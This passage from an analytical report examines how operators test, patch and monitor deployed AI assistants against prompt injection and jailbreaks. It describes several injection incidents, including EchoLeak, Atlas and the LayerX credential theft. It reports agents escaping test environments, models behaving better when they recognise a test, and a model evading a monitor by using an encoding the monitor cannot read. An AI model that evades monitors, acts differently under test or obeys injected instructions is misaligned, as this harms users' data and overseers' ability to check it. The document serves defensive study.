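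The copy must also keep the agent from escaping, because Claude models got out of their test environments in 2026. According to Kahn, Gray Swan attacks its own simulated environments to see whether an agent could escape, and monitors the agents during tests. The public can attack only models with their safeguards on. Some private tests use models without safeguards, and the participants have been vetted and have signed confidentiality agreements.

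A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. A test mailbox with three emails, one of which demands a passport number, doesn't look real. More realistic material should help, but the results can be hard to interpret. Dziemian and colleagues based some of their coding scenarios on real transcripts. Attacks succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time there, compared with 4.8 per cent in scenarios where agents used office and household tools. The researchers suggest that the rate was lower because the transcripts resembled the models' safety training, but the coding attacks may also have been harder to carry out.

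A cleaner comparison would insert the same attack into a recorded session, with the user's consent, and into an invented one. If the attack works more often in the recorded session, the invented tests have made the model look more secure than it is. Tests of permissions avoid this problem, because an account without permission to open a mailbox is blocked whether or not the session is a test.

Finally, scores can rise because a test suite has become training material. A model trained on a particular set of attacks will resist them, whether or not it has learned to resist others. Even without such training, old attacks make new models look more secure than they are. Of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues had collected, 16 per cent succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition, compared with 45 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But some of those attacks were made for Gemini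 2.5 Pro, and none were made for Gemini 3 Pro.

The organisers of both competitions therefore keep most of their attacks private and plan to replace them through new competitions. After the later competition, they gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave the British and American government institutes all of the attacks. A developer can use its share to improve its models, but those attacks then stop being a good test of them. The institutes also have attacks that worked on rivals' models and that the developer hasn't seen. Attacks that work on robust models transfer best to other models, so these would be a demanding test of the developer's next release. To keep the test useful, an institute would have to report the score without sharing the attacks, and the developer would then know that its system was vulnerable but not what to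 repair.

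## Repairing a system in service

A developer that knows which attack worked still has to decide what to change. If the weakness is in ordinary code, a programmer can usually find the faulty line. The output filter that EchoLeak bypassed, for example, recognised one way of writing a link and missed another. Once a programmer adds the second form, the filter removes every link written that way, regardless of the surrounding text, and anyone with access to the code can confirm this.

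The model that obeyed the email has no faulty line of code to fix. It followed the email's instructions using the same billions of parameters that let it follow the employee's. Nobody can identify which ones are wrong, so the developer trains the model on examples of the attack and hopes it learns to resist similar ones. Tests can show that the patched model resists those examples, but an attacker can reword or translate the email, and the developer doesn't know how many variants the patch covers. The training also changes parameters that the model uses for everything else. For example, the model may start to ignore a checklist in a document even when the employee has asked it to follow that checklist.

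### Where to make the repair

A patch is any change made in service to close a known weakness, and it doesn't have to be a change to the model. Suppose an outsider has found a wording that makes the email assistant leak mailbox content. The company and its provider have six options between them. The speeds in the table are rough estimates for organisations that have practised the change:

| Place | Example | Speed | What it stops | Side effects |
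|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The assistant loses access to the web | Minutes to hours | Every attack that needs the permission, including unknown ones | Employees lose a function |
| Surrounding software | The email program stops loading outside pictures | Hours to months | Every attack by that route | Usually few and predictable |
| Instructions | The system prompt warns the model about such emails | Minutes | Some wordings | Hard to predict |
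| Guard classifier | The filter learns to recognise the attack | Hours to days | The attack and many close variants | Some harmless emails get blocked |
| Model weights | The provider trains the model on the attack | Weeks | Possibly a broad class | Any behaviour may change |
| Rollback or shutdown | The old version returns, or the assistant goes offline | Minutes | Rollback stops only what the update introduced, shutdown stops everything | Old weaknesses return, or nobody has an assistant |

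Removing permissions protects against more attacks than other repairs that are as quick. Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that OpenAI introduced in June 2026, turns off live browsing, agent mode and deep research so that a successful prompt injection has fewer ways to send data out (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*). Users lose some of the product's most useful functions when they turn it on.

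Even this covers only the routes the designers thought of. In November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported that crafted content could get around the restrictions through a flaw in ChatGPT's preview of HTML, the language of web pages. OpenAI has patched the flaw. It was in the surrounding software, where a repair can close a route completely. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), Amazon fixed a similar leak in its assistant Q for Business by stopping the assistant from displaying links at all. That repair was cruder than OpenAI's and probably harder to get around.

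Changing a model's instructions is quick but unreliable. Bayoumi and colleagues tested a short reminder of the model's safety obligations, placed after the user's message. On Qwen2.5-7B, the reminder reduced the success rate of a fixed list of attacks from 34.0 to 23.3 per cent and barely changed refusals of harmless requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the success rate from 21.7 to 8.0 per cent, but wrongful refusals rose from 8.0 to 22.8 per cent on harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones. An operator therefore can't assume that a reminder will have the same side effects on another model. With the reminder in place on Qwen, attackers who had ten attempts succeeded with 60.3 per cent of requests.

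An operator can combine the options. It might remove a permission within the hour, retrain the filter by the next day, and restore the permission once the software is fixed.

### Blocking an attack after seeing it once

Fast repair of filters became a research topic with Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*. They observed that attackers had broken even strong new defences within hours of release, and proposed that developers become quick at learning from successful attacks instead of trying to prevent all of them. Their experiment went as follows:

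1. They took six families of jailbreak, such as writing a request in cipher, hiding it in an unfinished computer program, or approaching it gradually over a conversation.
2. The defender saw one successful example from each family.
3. A language model wrote 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests.
4. The defence learned from the examples, the imitations and a stock of harmless conversations.
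5. The team then tested it on new attacks of the same kind, and on variants it had not seen, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher.

One study compared five defences on three models. The first used text patterns that matched the attacks. The second trained the guard classifier further, and the third trained a simpler classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts. The fourth gave the guard classifier the five known attacks most similar to the user's prompt, and the fifth added a protective sentence to that prompt.

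Further training of the guard classifier worked best. It cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on the variants. Most of the benefit depended on the imitations. Without them, attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent when the classifier was trained on all of them. Text patterns worked well against the original attacks but much less well against the variants, as one would expect of rules that match particular wording.

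All five defences made the system refuse more harmless requests. The increase was smallest for the retrained classifier, partly because Peng and colleagues reset its threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged. They acknowledge that the classifier may also have adapted to WildChat, the collection of real conversations that supplied the harmless requests for both training and testing. An operator could get the same advantage by training on its own traffic, if its privacy rules allow that.

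This approach assumes that someone notices successful attacks, even if only after the system has sent its answer. In the experiment, the defender could not miss one, because a large model judged every answer and its verdict defined success. Real operators do miss attacks, or notice them late. An EchoLeak victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image, and OpenAI took weeks to find its agent's breach of the Medicare portal.

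Peng and colleagues add that rapid response suits misuse in which each failure does little harm. If a single answer can cause a disaster, the repair comes too late. The unseen variants were also chosen in advance, so the 15-fold figure doesn't show how well the filter would work against someone who studied it after the repair.

### Later tests of fast filter repair

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested repair over a longer period, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5 per cent nine months later. Retraining it weekly on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, cut the share it missed over the whole period from 4 to 0.3 per cent, at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

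This works because most jailbreaks changed slowly, so a detector trained on one week's jailbreaks could recognise the next week's. If an attack resembles nothing before it, the detector labels it harmless, and the next week's version is trained on that wrong label.

Piet and colleagues therefore added a second detector. It separates the suspected trick from the question it came with, attaches the trick to questions already known to be harmful, and checks whether a model now answers them. This detector missed 4.1 per cent of effective jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, but it caught some new kinds that the first missed. It is the more interesting result for rapid response because it helps defenders notice new jailbreaks. Both results assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it.

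Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, measured how quickly a filter learns and how much it forgets. Llama Guard, a widely used filter, caught 72 per cent of plainly worded harmful requests but only 12 per cent when they were encoded in Base64, a standard way of representing data as text. AdaptiveGuard flags inputs that look unlike its training data and updates itself on them. It reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard, though the slowest case took 38. Its median score on older material hardly changed during the updates and was 85 per cent afterwards, on a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms.

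Both studies support the claim that a filter can learn to recognize new attacks with few resources and without forgetting much. But AdaptiveGuard relies on attacks looking unusual, so an email like the one used in EchoLeak could get past it.

### OpenAI's loop for its Atlas browser

A developer can also avoid waiting for outsiders by making the attacks itself. In December 2025, OpenAI described how it did this for Atlas, a browser with an agent that could click and type on the user's behalf:

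1. An automated attacker, a language model that OpenAI trained by rewarding successful attacks, proposes text to hide in an email or a web page.
2. A simulator runs the agent on that text and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the text and tries again, several times, before settling on a final version.
4. When it discovers a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks that still work. It also uses the records to improve monitoring, instructions and other safeguards.
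5. OpenAI releases the new agent to all users.

This loop produced the attack with the resignation letter. One retrained agent had already reached every Atlas user by the time the post was published.

The post gives no cycle length and no attack success rate before or after the retraining. It shows that OpenAI had a process for repair, but not how much the process achieved. In Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, says that such testing catches obvious failures without changing "the underlying dynamic". He wanted clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they follow. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre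 had given a similar warning that month and advised organisations to limit the impact of attacks.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) described a stronger attacker that trained alongside the models it attacked. In a copy of a public competition, it found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. One class of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained against GPT-Red. GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against the new model 0.05 per cent of the time. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no rise in unnecessary refusals.

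That is strong evidence that retraining can repair a model's response to known attacks. The figure of 0.05 per cent is weaker evidence about unknown attacks, because GPT-5.6 Sol had trained against the same attacker, although the test used settings that were new to it. Testing can also expose flaws faster than developers can fix them. GPT-Red made an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office sell expensive goods for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order, and OpenAI was still testing the new safeguards when it published its results.

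OpenAI has discontinued the Atlas browser and moved its agent functions to ChatGPT and Codex. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave users about 30 days to move before Atlas was due to stop working on 9 August 2026, and warned that a discontinued browser might no longer get security updates. Any resistance the model had learned could carry over with it, but the new products have features such as downloads and support for account logins, so the tests done on Atlas need to be repeated in ChatGPT and Codex.

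### EchoLeak as an ordinary repair

Aim Security and Microsoft handled the EchoLeak flaw through coordinated disclosure, the usual procedure for software flaws. The finder tells the vendor privately, the vendor repairs the flaw, and then both publish. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 but found further problems around the flaw in May, so Aim Security waited for the full repair before publishing.

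Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, told Goldman that the repair took five months, which was "on the (very) high side". One reason was that this kind of flaw was so new that it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. OpenAI took about two months at most to fix ShadowLeak. It learned of the flaw in June 2025, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* records a fix in early August.

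Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install and could not delay the update. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes certain links and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. Restricting Copilot's access this way has the usual drawback of blocking useful information, since a supplier's email may contain exactly what the employee is asking about.

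None of this changed the model's tendency to follow instructions in emails. *Trust No AI* describes an earlier flaw in the same assistant, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. A malicious email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link for the user to click. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products, and the ReLeak attacks on Copilot came a year later. Microsoft may have repaired every reported route correctly, but this class of attack remained possible. Gruss thinks a lasting repair requires agents that separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

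### Do AI flaws fit the numbering system?

EchoLeak's number, CVE-2025-32711, comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each publicly known flaw an identifier so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The record, as shown by GCVE (2025), lists the product as Microsoft 365 Copilot and has a dash in place of the affected version. A tag marks the product as an exclusively hosted service.

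Many companies install GitLab on their own servers. For a prompt-injection flaw in GitLab, CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists the exact affected versions, such as those from 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, so an administrator can check the installed version and know whether to update. A Copilot customer, by contrast, learns that there was a flaw and has to trust Microsoft that it is gone. The number assigned to the Copilot flaw still gives researchers a common name for it and leaves a public record.

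CVE records are designed for flaws that a version either has or doesn't have, so they fit flaws in a model's behaviour less well. A jailbreak may work one time in five on one model and one time in fifty on its successor, and nobody has settled whether the successor is "affected", or whether a reworded attack is a new flaw. Minutes of the CVE Board describe a draft playbook on when flaws in AI systems should receive CVE numbers. The working group behind it emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. EchoLeak supports this, since Microsoft could repair it without retraining a model.

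OpenAI assigns identifying numbers to flaws in its own products, but its policy covers only technical vulnerabilities found outside its standard internal security processes (OpenAI, 2025). The resignation-letter attack, which OpenAI's own attacker found, would therefore not get a number. The count of a company's numbered flaws is thus a poor measure of how many it has repaired.

A sensible division would be to assign a CVE number to each attack route that a vendor can close, such as a filter that misses a link, and to publish behavioural weaknesses as dated attack success rates for named models. Numbering every prompt wording that succeeds would overwhelm the CVE programme, which is already struggling. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* reports a forecast of 70,135 new entries in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reports that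 software developers can't keep up with the volume of vulnerability reports, some of which are completely wrong.

Vendors short of time will want to postpone fixing flaws that look harmless, which is risky with agents. OpenAI reports that testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found ordinary software flaws in its agent product and at first thought no attacker could use them. The testers then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time.

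Coordinated disclosure is also harder when one attack works on many products. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a web page by the security firm LayerX that led six browser agents to act as if they were playing a game in which wrong answers win. All six then copied a user's login credentials for the attacker. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, while Anthropic attempted a fix that failed. Perplexity closed the report without acting, and three smaller companies never replied.

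LayerX informed the companies between October 2025 and January 2026 (文少, 2026, *ChatGPT、Anthropic等六款AI浏览器被曝安全漏洞，用户面临隐私泄露风险*) and published its findings in June. One maintainer can fix a flaw in shared code for everyone, but here each company had to repair its own agent. By LayerX's account, the method still worked on at least one of the agents when it became public. Waiting longer would have kept the method from attackers but left users of the unrepaired browsers without a warning.

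### How many attacks succeed before the repair

Repair time matters because attacks continue until the system is fixed. Suppose people use a working attack 200 times a day. The operator discovers it after three days, takes two days to build a fix, and rolls the fix out evenly to all users over two more. On average, half the users are unprotected during the rollout, so those two days count as one. The attack therefore succeeds 200 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 1,200 times.

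In general, if the attack succeeds *a* times a day, and detection takes *D* days, repair *F* days and an even rollout *R* days, the total is *a*(*D* + *F* + *R*/2). Here are three cases:

| | Before detection | During repair | During rollout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection after 3 days | 600 | 400 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Detection after 6 hours | 50 | 400 | 200 | 650 |
| Detection after 6 hours, and the operator immediately switches off the function under attack | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

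Faster detection nearly halves the total. Of the remaining 650 successes, 600 happen while the operator knows about the attack, so better monitoring can hardly reduce the total further. The operator needs a quicker repair or a switch.

Attacks also spread when people share them. If an attack is used 200 times a day at first and its use doubles daily, it succeeds about 19,700 times when detected after three days and about 2,700 times when detected after six hours. The earlier detection prevents 86 per cent of the successes, compared with 46 per cent if use stays at 200 a day.

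The calculation assumes that the fix works completely. Peng and colleagues measured an average reduction in attack success of 93.6 per cent on unseen variants. If the attackers switch to variants and the fix reduces their success by that much, about 13 attacks a day still succeed, which adds another 650 after 51 days. An operator that closes the incident on the day the rollout ends will not count them. The formula also does not measure harm, since one successful attack may expose a single email or a whole mailbox.

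### Repairs that break something else

A patch can stop an attack but make the service worse in ways the average refusal rate may not show. For example, an old filter and its repaired version might each block 50 of 10,000 harmless test emails, with only 20 blocked by both. The rate is unchanged, but the new filter blocks 30 emails that used to get through. If all 30 come from one Polish supplier, the company has a problem. Peng and colleagues' method of resetting the threshold could have this effect, because it keeps the number of refusals steady without ensuring that the same requests are refused. The operator should therefore compare the two versions' decisions on each email.

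The comparison has to be wider for retrained models, because retraining can affect tasks unrelated to the attack. OpenAI points out that a model can also appear more secure by doing less. For example, an assistant that ignores every email will resist all hostile ones. Tests after a repair should therefore include tasks in which the model is supposed to act on what it reads, such as following a colleague's checklist.

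A gradual rollout lets the operator stop when the first users complain. But in the example above, every extra day of rollout allows another 100 successful attacks, which may be acceptable if the attack produces rude poems but is serious if it empties mailboxes. If the operator has to withdraw the new version, the old weakness returns, so the operator should keep the function under attack switched off until a corrected patch is ready.

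### Copies that no patch reaches

Everything so far assumes that the person making the repair controls the running system. OpenAI could give Atlas a closing date, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do the same for copies that other people have downloaded. It can publish a better version, remove the old file from its site and warn users, but it can't make anyone switch.

A company that runs such a model in good faith can still protect itself by changing permissions, software, instructions and filters, without touching the parameters. Bayoumi and colleagues' layered defence works this way, with the drawbacks and gaps already described. Numbered flaws could be more useful here than for hosted services, because a parameter file doesn't change silently and a record could list exactly which files are affected. The list would never be complete, though, because people train their own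 versions from the original, and each new file may have the same weakness.

Misuse is different, because the person running the copy doesn't want the repair. A car maker can recall faulty brakes because most owners want them fixed. Somebody who uses an old model to get forbidden answers will leave out the filter and keep the old file. Attackers choose which copy to run, so even if only 30 per cent of copies never receive an update, all 200 daily successes may continue indefinitely. If attacks were spread evenly across copies, 60 would continue. The developer's last chance to prevent these attacks is before it publishes the parameters.

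## Whether assurance can keep up with technical change

Operators need time to monitor, test and repair a system, and it may change again before they finish. This suggests an argument that continuous assurance cannot work:

1. AI systems change faster than anyone can repeat a full assessment.
2. Evidence about one version carries over only weakly to the next.
3. Attackers gain from the same technical progress as developers.
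4. Staff, standards and rules adapt more slowly still.
5. So the system in service is usually not the one that somebody verified.

The argument depends mainly on the first two premises together. Frequent changes would do little harm if evidence carried over well, and the operator could simply test each version again if changes were rare. The third premise explains why even an unchanged system needs new tests, and the fourth explains why the problem doesn't go away by itself.

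### How often the evidence is current

If an assistant changes every *D* days and a full reassessment takes *T* days, the operator has current evidence for (*D* − *T*)/*D* of the time. This assumes that each change ships at once and the testers start work the same day, so each version runs without current evidence for its first *T* days. With a change every 14 days and a 10-day reassessment, the operator has current evidence for 4 days in 14, or 29 per cent of the time. If *T* exceeds *D*, the next version arrives before the testers finish, and the evidence is never current.

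| | Tests take 1 day | Tests take 10 days | Tests take 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change every 14 days | 93% | 29% | never |
| A change every 30 days | 97% | 67% | never |
| A change every 90 days | 99% | 89% | 67% |

The argument's conclusion is about what is "usually" true, so on this formula it holds when a reassessment takes more than half the time between changes. Whether it does depends on the operator, and many operators could work this out from their own records.

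"Never" applies only if changes come at regular intervals. If they come at random, with the same chance every day, the share is e^(−*T*/*D*). With an average of 14 days between changes and 10 days of testing, the share is 49 per cent instead of 29. Even with 20 days of testing it is 24 per cent, because a few versions last long enough for the testers to finish testing them. An operator can get a similar benefit by saving up small changes and releasing them together.

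The operator can also hold each version back until the testers have finished. Every version in service then has current evidence, but each improvement reaches users 10 days late. If testing takes 20 days and the developers finish a version every 14, a single team of testers can't keep up, and about 30 per cent of versions will never ship.

Holding back a security patch does more harm. An attack that succeeds 200 times a day will succeed another 2,000 times while a finished patch waits 10 days for its full assessment. It makes more sense to run the regression suite overnight, ship the patch, and do the rest of the testing afterwards. The operator then has to admit that, for those 10 days, the evidence for some claims is out of date.

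The formula treats the system as if it had a single claim. In the example of the shop's customer-service assistant, the claim about hidden instructions needed new tests four times in a year. If each round of tests took 10 days, the evidence for that claim would have been out of date for 40 days and current for 89 per cent of the year. The evidence for the refund limit was current all year.

### How fast systems change

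Leading models replace one another quickly. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours, twice the figure for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 came out a week after Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

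But these are intervals between releases by rival companies, and Google's customers don't get a new model when Anthropic releases one. Anthropic's own 2026 releases included Opus 4.6 in February, Fable 5 in June and Opus 5.5 in September. A customer who moved to each of them would have changed models about every three and a half months. If testing took 10 days after each move, the evidence would have been current about 90 per cent of the time.

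Customers who rent a model and keep using the same one may see even fewer changes. The changes that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suspected at commercial endpoints average about one per endpoint every 20 months. The true rate may be higher, but this is far less often than every 14 days.

The operator makes many of the frequent changes itself, such as rewriting the instructions, connecting another mailbox or adding a tool, and it can choose when to make them.

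The best evidence that technical change is speeding up comes from a study by the non-profit evaluator METR, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

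This is based on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

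Outsiders can't check the most important evidence that AI R&D is accelerating at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that somebody who looked only at Anthropic's public models, which are the ones customers run, could still argue that there was one jump and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is clear once the internal models are included.

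Faster improvement also doesn't have to mean more frequent releases. A developer whose research goes twice as fast can keep its schedule and make each step twice as large, which doesn't affect the first premise but makes the second one worse. It can also keep the steps the same size and release twice as often. If the interval between releases falls from 110 days to 55, an operator whose tests take 10 days will hardly notice the drop in coverage from 91 to 82 per cent, but one whose tests take 40 days will see coverage fall from 64 to 27 per cent.

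So for most operators, the first premise holds for thorough tests but not for quick ones. The eleven weeks METR took are a fair guide to how long thorough work takes, although METR was studying the pace of research, not security. An outside team that spent that long testing each new Claude model would have current findings about 30 per cent of the time.

### Which evidence survives a new version

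Evidence that a model is vulnerable carries over to other models better than evidence that it is secure. Testers should try any attack that beat the last version on the new one, because it may well work again. The attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected against Opus 4.5 often beat other models too. A failed attack predicts much less. Google's retrained Gemini resisted most of the attacks made for its predecessor, but new attacks then succeeded against it.

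Newer models are not necessarily more secure just because they are more capable. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, uses data from a public attack competition to compare models' scores on hard science questions with how often strong attacks beat them. Capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI thinks the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them.

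Recent estimates of what attacks cost fit that explanation. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, and it estimated that a universal jailbreak for either would cost at least $14,000. FAR.AI did break the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A customer who relied on old test results when switching between these models could have badly misjudged how secure the new one was.

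Changing a model can make its filter less effective, so the filter may need new tests even if it hasn't changed. AISI points out that a more capable model may understand a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't. An attacker can then use it to converse with the model without the monitor detecting a problem.

When test results on an old model apply only weakly to a new one, an operator can count each old trial as a fraction of a new trial. The shop in the earlier example based its claim about hidden instructions on 299 failed attacks. If it counts each as a tenth of a trial on the new model, they are worth about 30, and it needs about 270 more to support the same claim. If it counts each as half, it needs about 150. But somebody has to choose the fraction, and an operator in a hurry will choose one that is too high. A fair way to set it would be to check how well results from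 before earlier updates predicted results after them.

The second premise therefore holds for evidence about how a model behaves under attack, but not for evidence that never depended on the model.

### What attackers gain

AI systems have become much better at breaking into computers. In its December 2025 report, AISI still found that models struggled with realistic attacks that required success at several stages. In one simulated network with nine goals, models increasingly achieved the easiest of the first three but seldom the other two. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra completed the hardest simulated network AISI had built (Kovacs, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, 2026). The network imitated a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

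The breach of the Medicare portal shows that such abilities work on real websites as well as in a simulated company. They threaten an AI system's hosting, passwords and unpatched servers. AI also helps with attacks on the model itself. For example, OpenAI's GPT-Red found successful prompt injections in far more scenarios than human testers did.

Attackers don't get all this when defenders do, though. The strongest models have filters, and their developers can close accounts, so a criminal may prefer an open-weight model that he can run in private. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed on cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

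A four-month gap still helps a defender who has early access to a strong model. The defender can attack its own system with abilities that most outsiders will have to wait months to use without safeguards, and fix the weaknesses it finds. This advantage is shrinking, and it doesn't protect against an attacker who jailbreaks or steals the strong model.

The best evidence against the third premise is that some defences have become much harder to beat. AISI's specialists looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes to find one in the first and more than seven hours in the second. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement.

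The result is impressive, but two systems are too few to show a trend. The two times also measure different kinds of work, since finding and applying a public attack took 10 minutes, whereas inventing a new one took seven hours. If somebody published the new attack, others might also be able to use it in 10 minutes, until the developer fixed the weakness. Biological misuse is also one of the best-defended subjects. AISI found jailbreaks much more easily in others, and it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

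FAR.AI's later figure has the same problem. Having to spend $14,000 would deter a bored teenager but not a criminal gang, and a thousand people sharing the resulting jailbreak would pay $14 each. One advantage of measuring attacks in money rather than experts' hours is that hours will reflect less of what an attack requires as automated attackers take over the work.

Attackers gain from technical progress, but well-funded developers have at times gained more. Smaller operators can't assume the same of their own systems, because those developers put a great deal of work into preventing a few kinds of misuse.

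### Institutions that move slowly

The evidence for the fourth premise is strong. Europe is still waiting for security standards that the Commission requested in 2023, and practitioners told NIST that vendors release new versions faster than operators can adapt their monitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes about this mismatch in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Few legislatures finish a large bill and its regulations in four years, which by his account is how long models took to go from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

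Outside review can lag even when the reviewers have excellent access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models' catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out 113 days later, on 5 November, and Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in the meantime, which limited the review's use as an early warning.

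Governments can still act fast when they give an order instead of writing a rule. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* recounts that a jailbreak raised fears about the model's hacking abilities, and that on 12 June the US government barred non-US citizens from using Fable 5 and the related Claude Mythos. Anthropic could not separate users by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after Anthropic addressed the weakness, and users got Fable 5 back the next day.

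The order came three days after the release, and the model returned 19 days after the order. This shows that a state can enforce a repair within weeks. But the order was very blunt, since every customer lost a product over a weakness that few would ever have used. An operator whose business depended on Fable 5 would have needed a second model ready, with its own current assurance evidence.

### Testing and repairing by machine

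Coverage depends only on the ratio of *T* to *D*. If AI lets developers change systems twice as fast and testers assess them twice as fast, the share of time with current evidence stays the same. The most promising reply to the argument is therefore to automate assurance too.

Google and OpenAI already run automated attackers against their models and train on the results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes a further step, in which AI agents at Anthropic worked as researchers on ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents reduced these failures, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

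This is evidence that machines can devise repairs as well as find faults, but it is limited to small models and to failures that somebody had already defined and could score. A prompt injection that steals a file is quite easy to score, because software can check whether the file left, but a morning summary that omits one email without saying so is hard to score. The agents were also working on a model's own tendencies, not against an adversary who would study the repair and look for a way around it.

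Human judgement limits how much automation can speed up testing, however clever the agents are. Suppose 8 of the 10 days of testing are machine work and 2 are a person's judgement about objectives, odd results and whether to ship. Making the machine work ten times faster cuts the total to 2.8 days and, with a change every 14 days, raises coverage from 29 to 80 per cent. Infinitely fast machines would raise it only to 86 per cent. If changes then come every 7 days, coverage with the 2.8-day assessment drops to 60 per cent, and the two human days account for most of the shortfall.

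A company in this position will be tempted to let a model do the judging as well. That may be reasonable for routine updates, provided the judging model comes from a different developer and people sometimes check its judgments against their own.

### Limits that a new model cannot lift

The shop's refund limit needed no new tests when the model changed, because the payment service enforced it. Security by design extends this approach to whole agents. For a claim of this kind, *D* is the time between changes to a small piece of ordinary software, and this may be years.

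This seems to be the best single answer to the first two premises, and it is available to small operators who can't afford a red team. Two things weaken it over time:

- Stronger attackers can go after the software that enforces the limit. A payment service that nobody could break into in 2025 may not withstand an attacker with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra. Its evidence survives a change of model, but the operator still has to renew it as attackers improve.
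- Operators keep raising the limits. A better model can do more useful work if it may read more mailboxes and spend more money, and that is often the reason for buying it.

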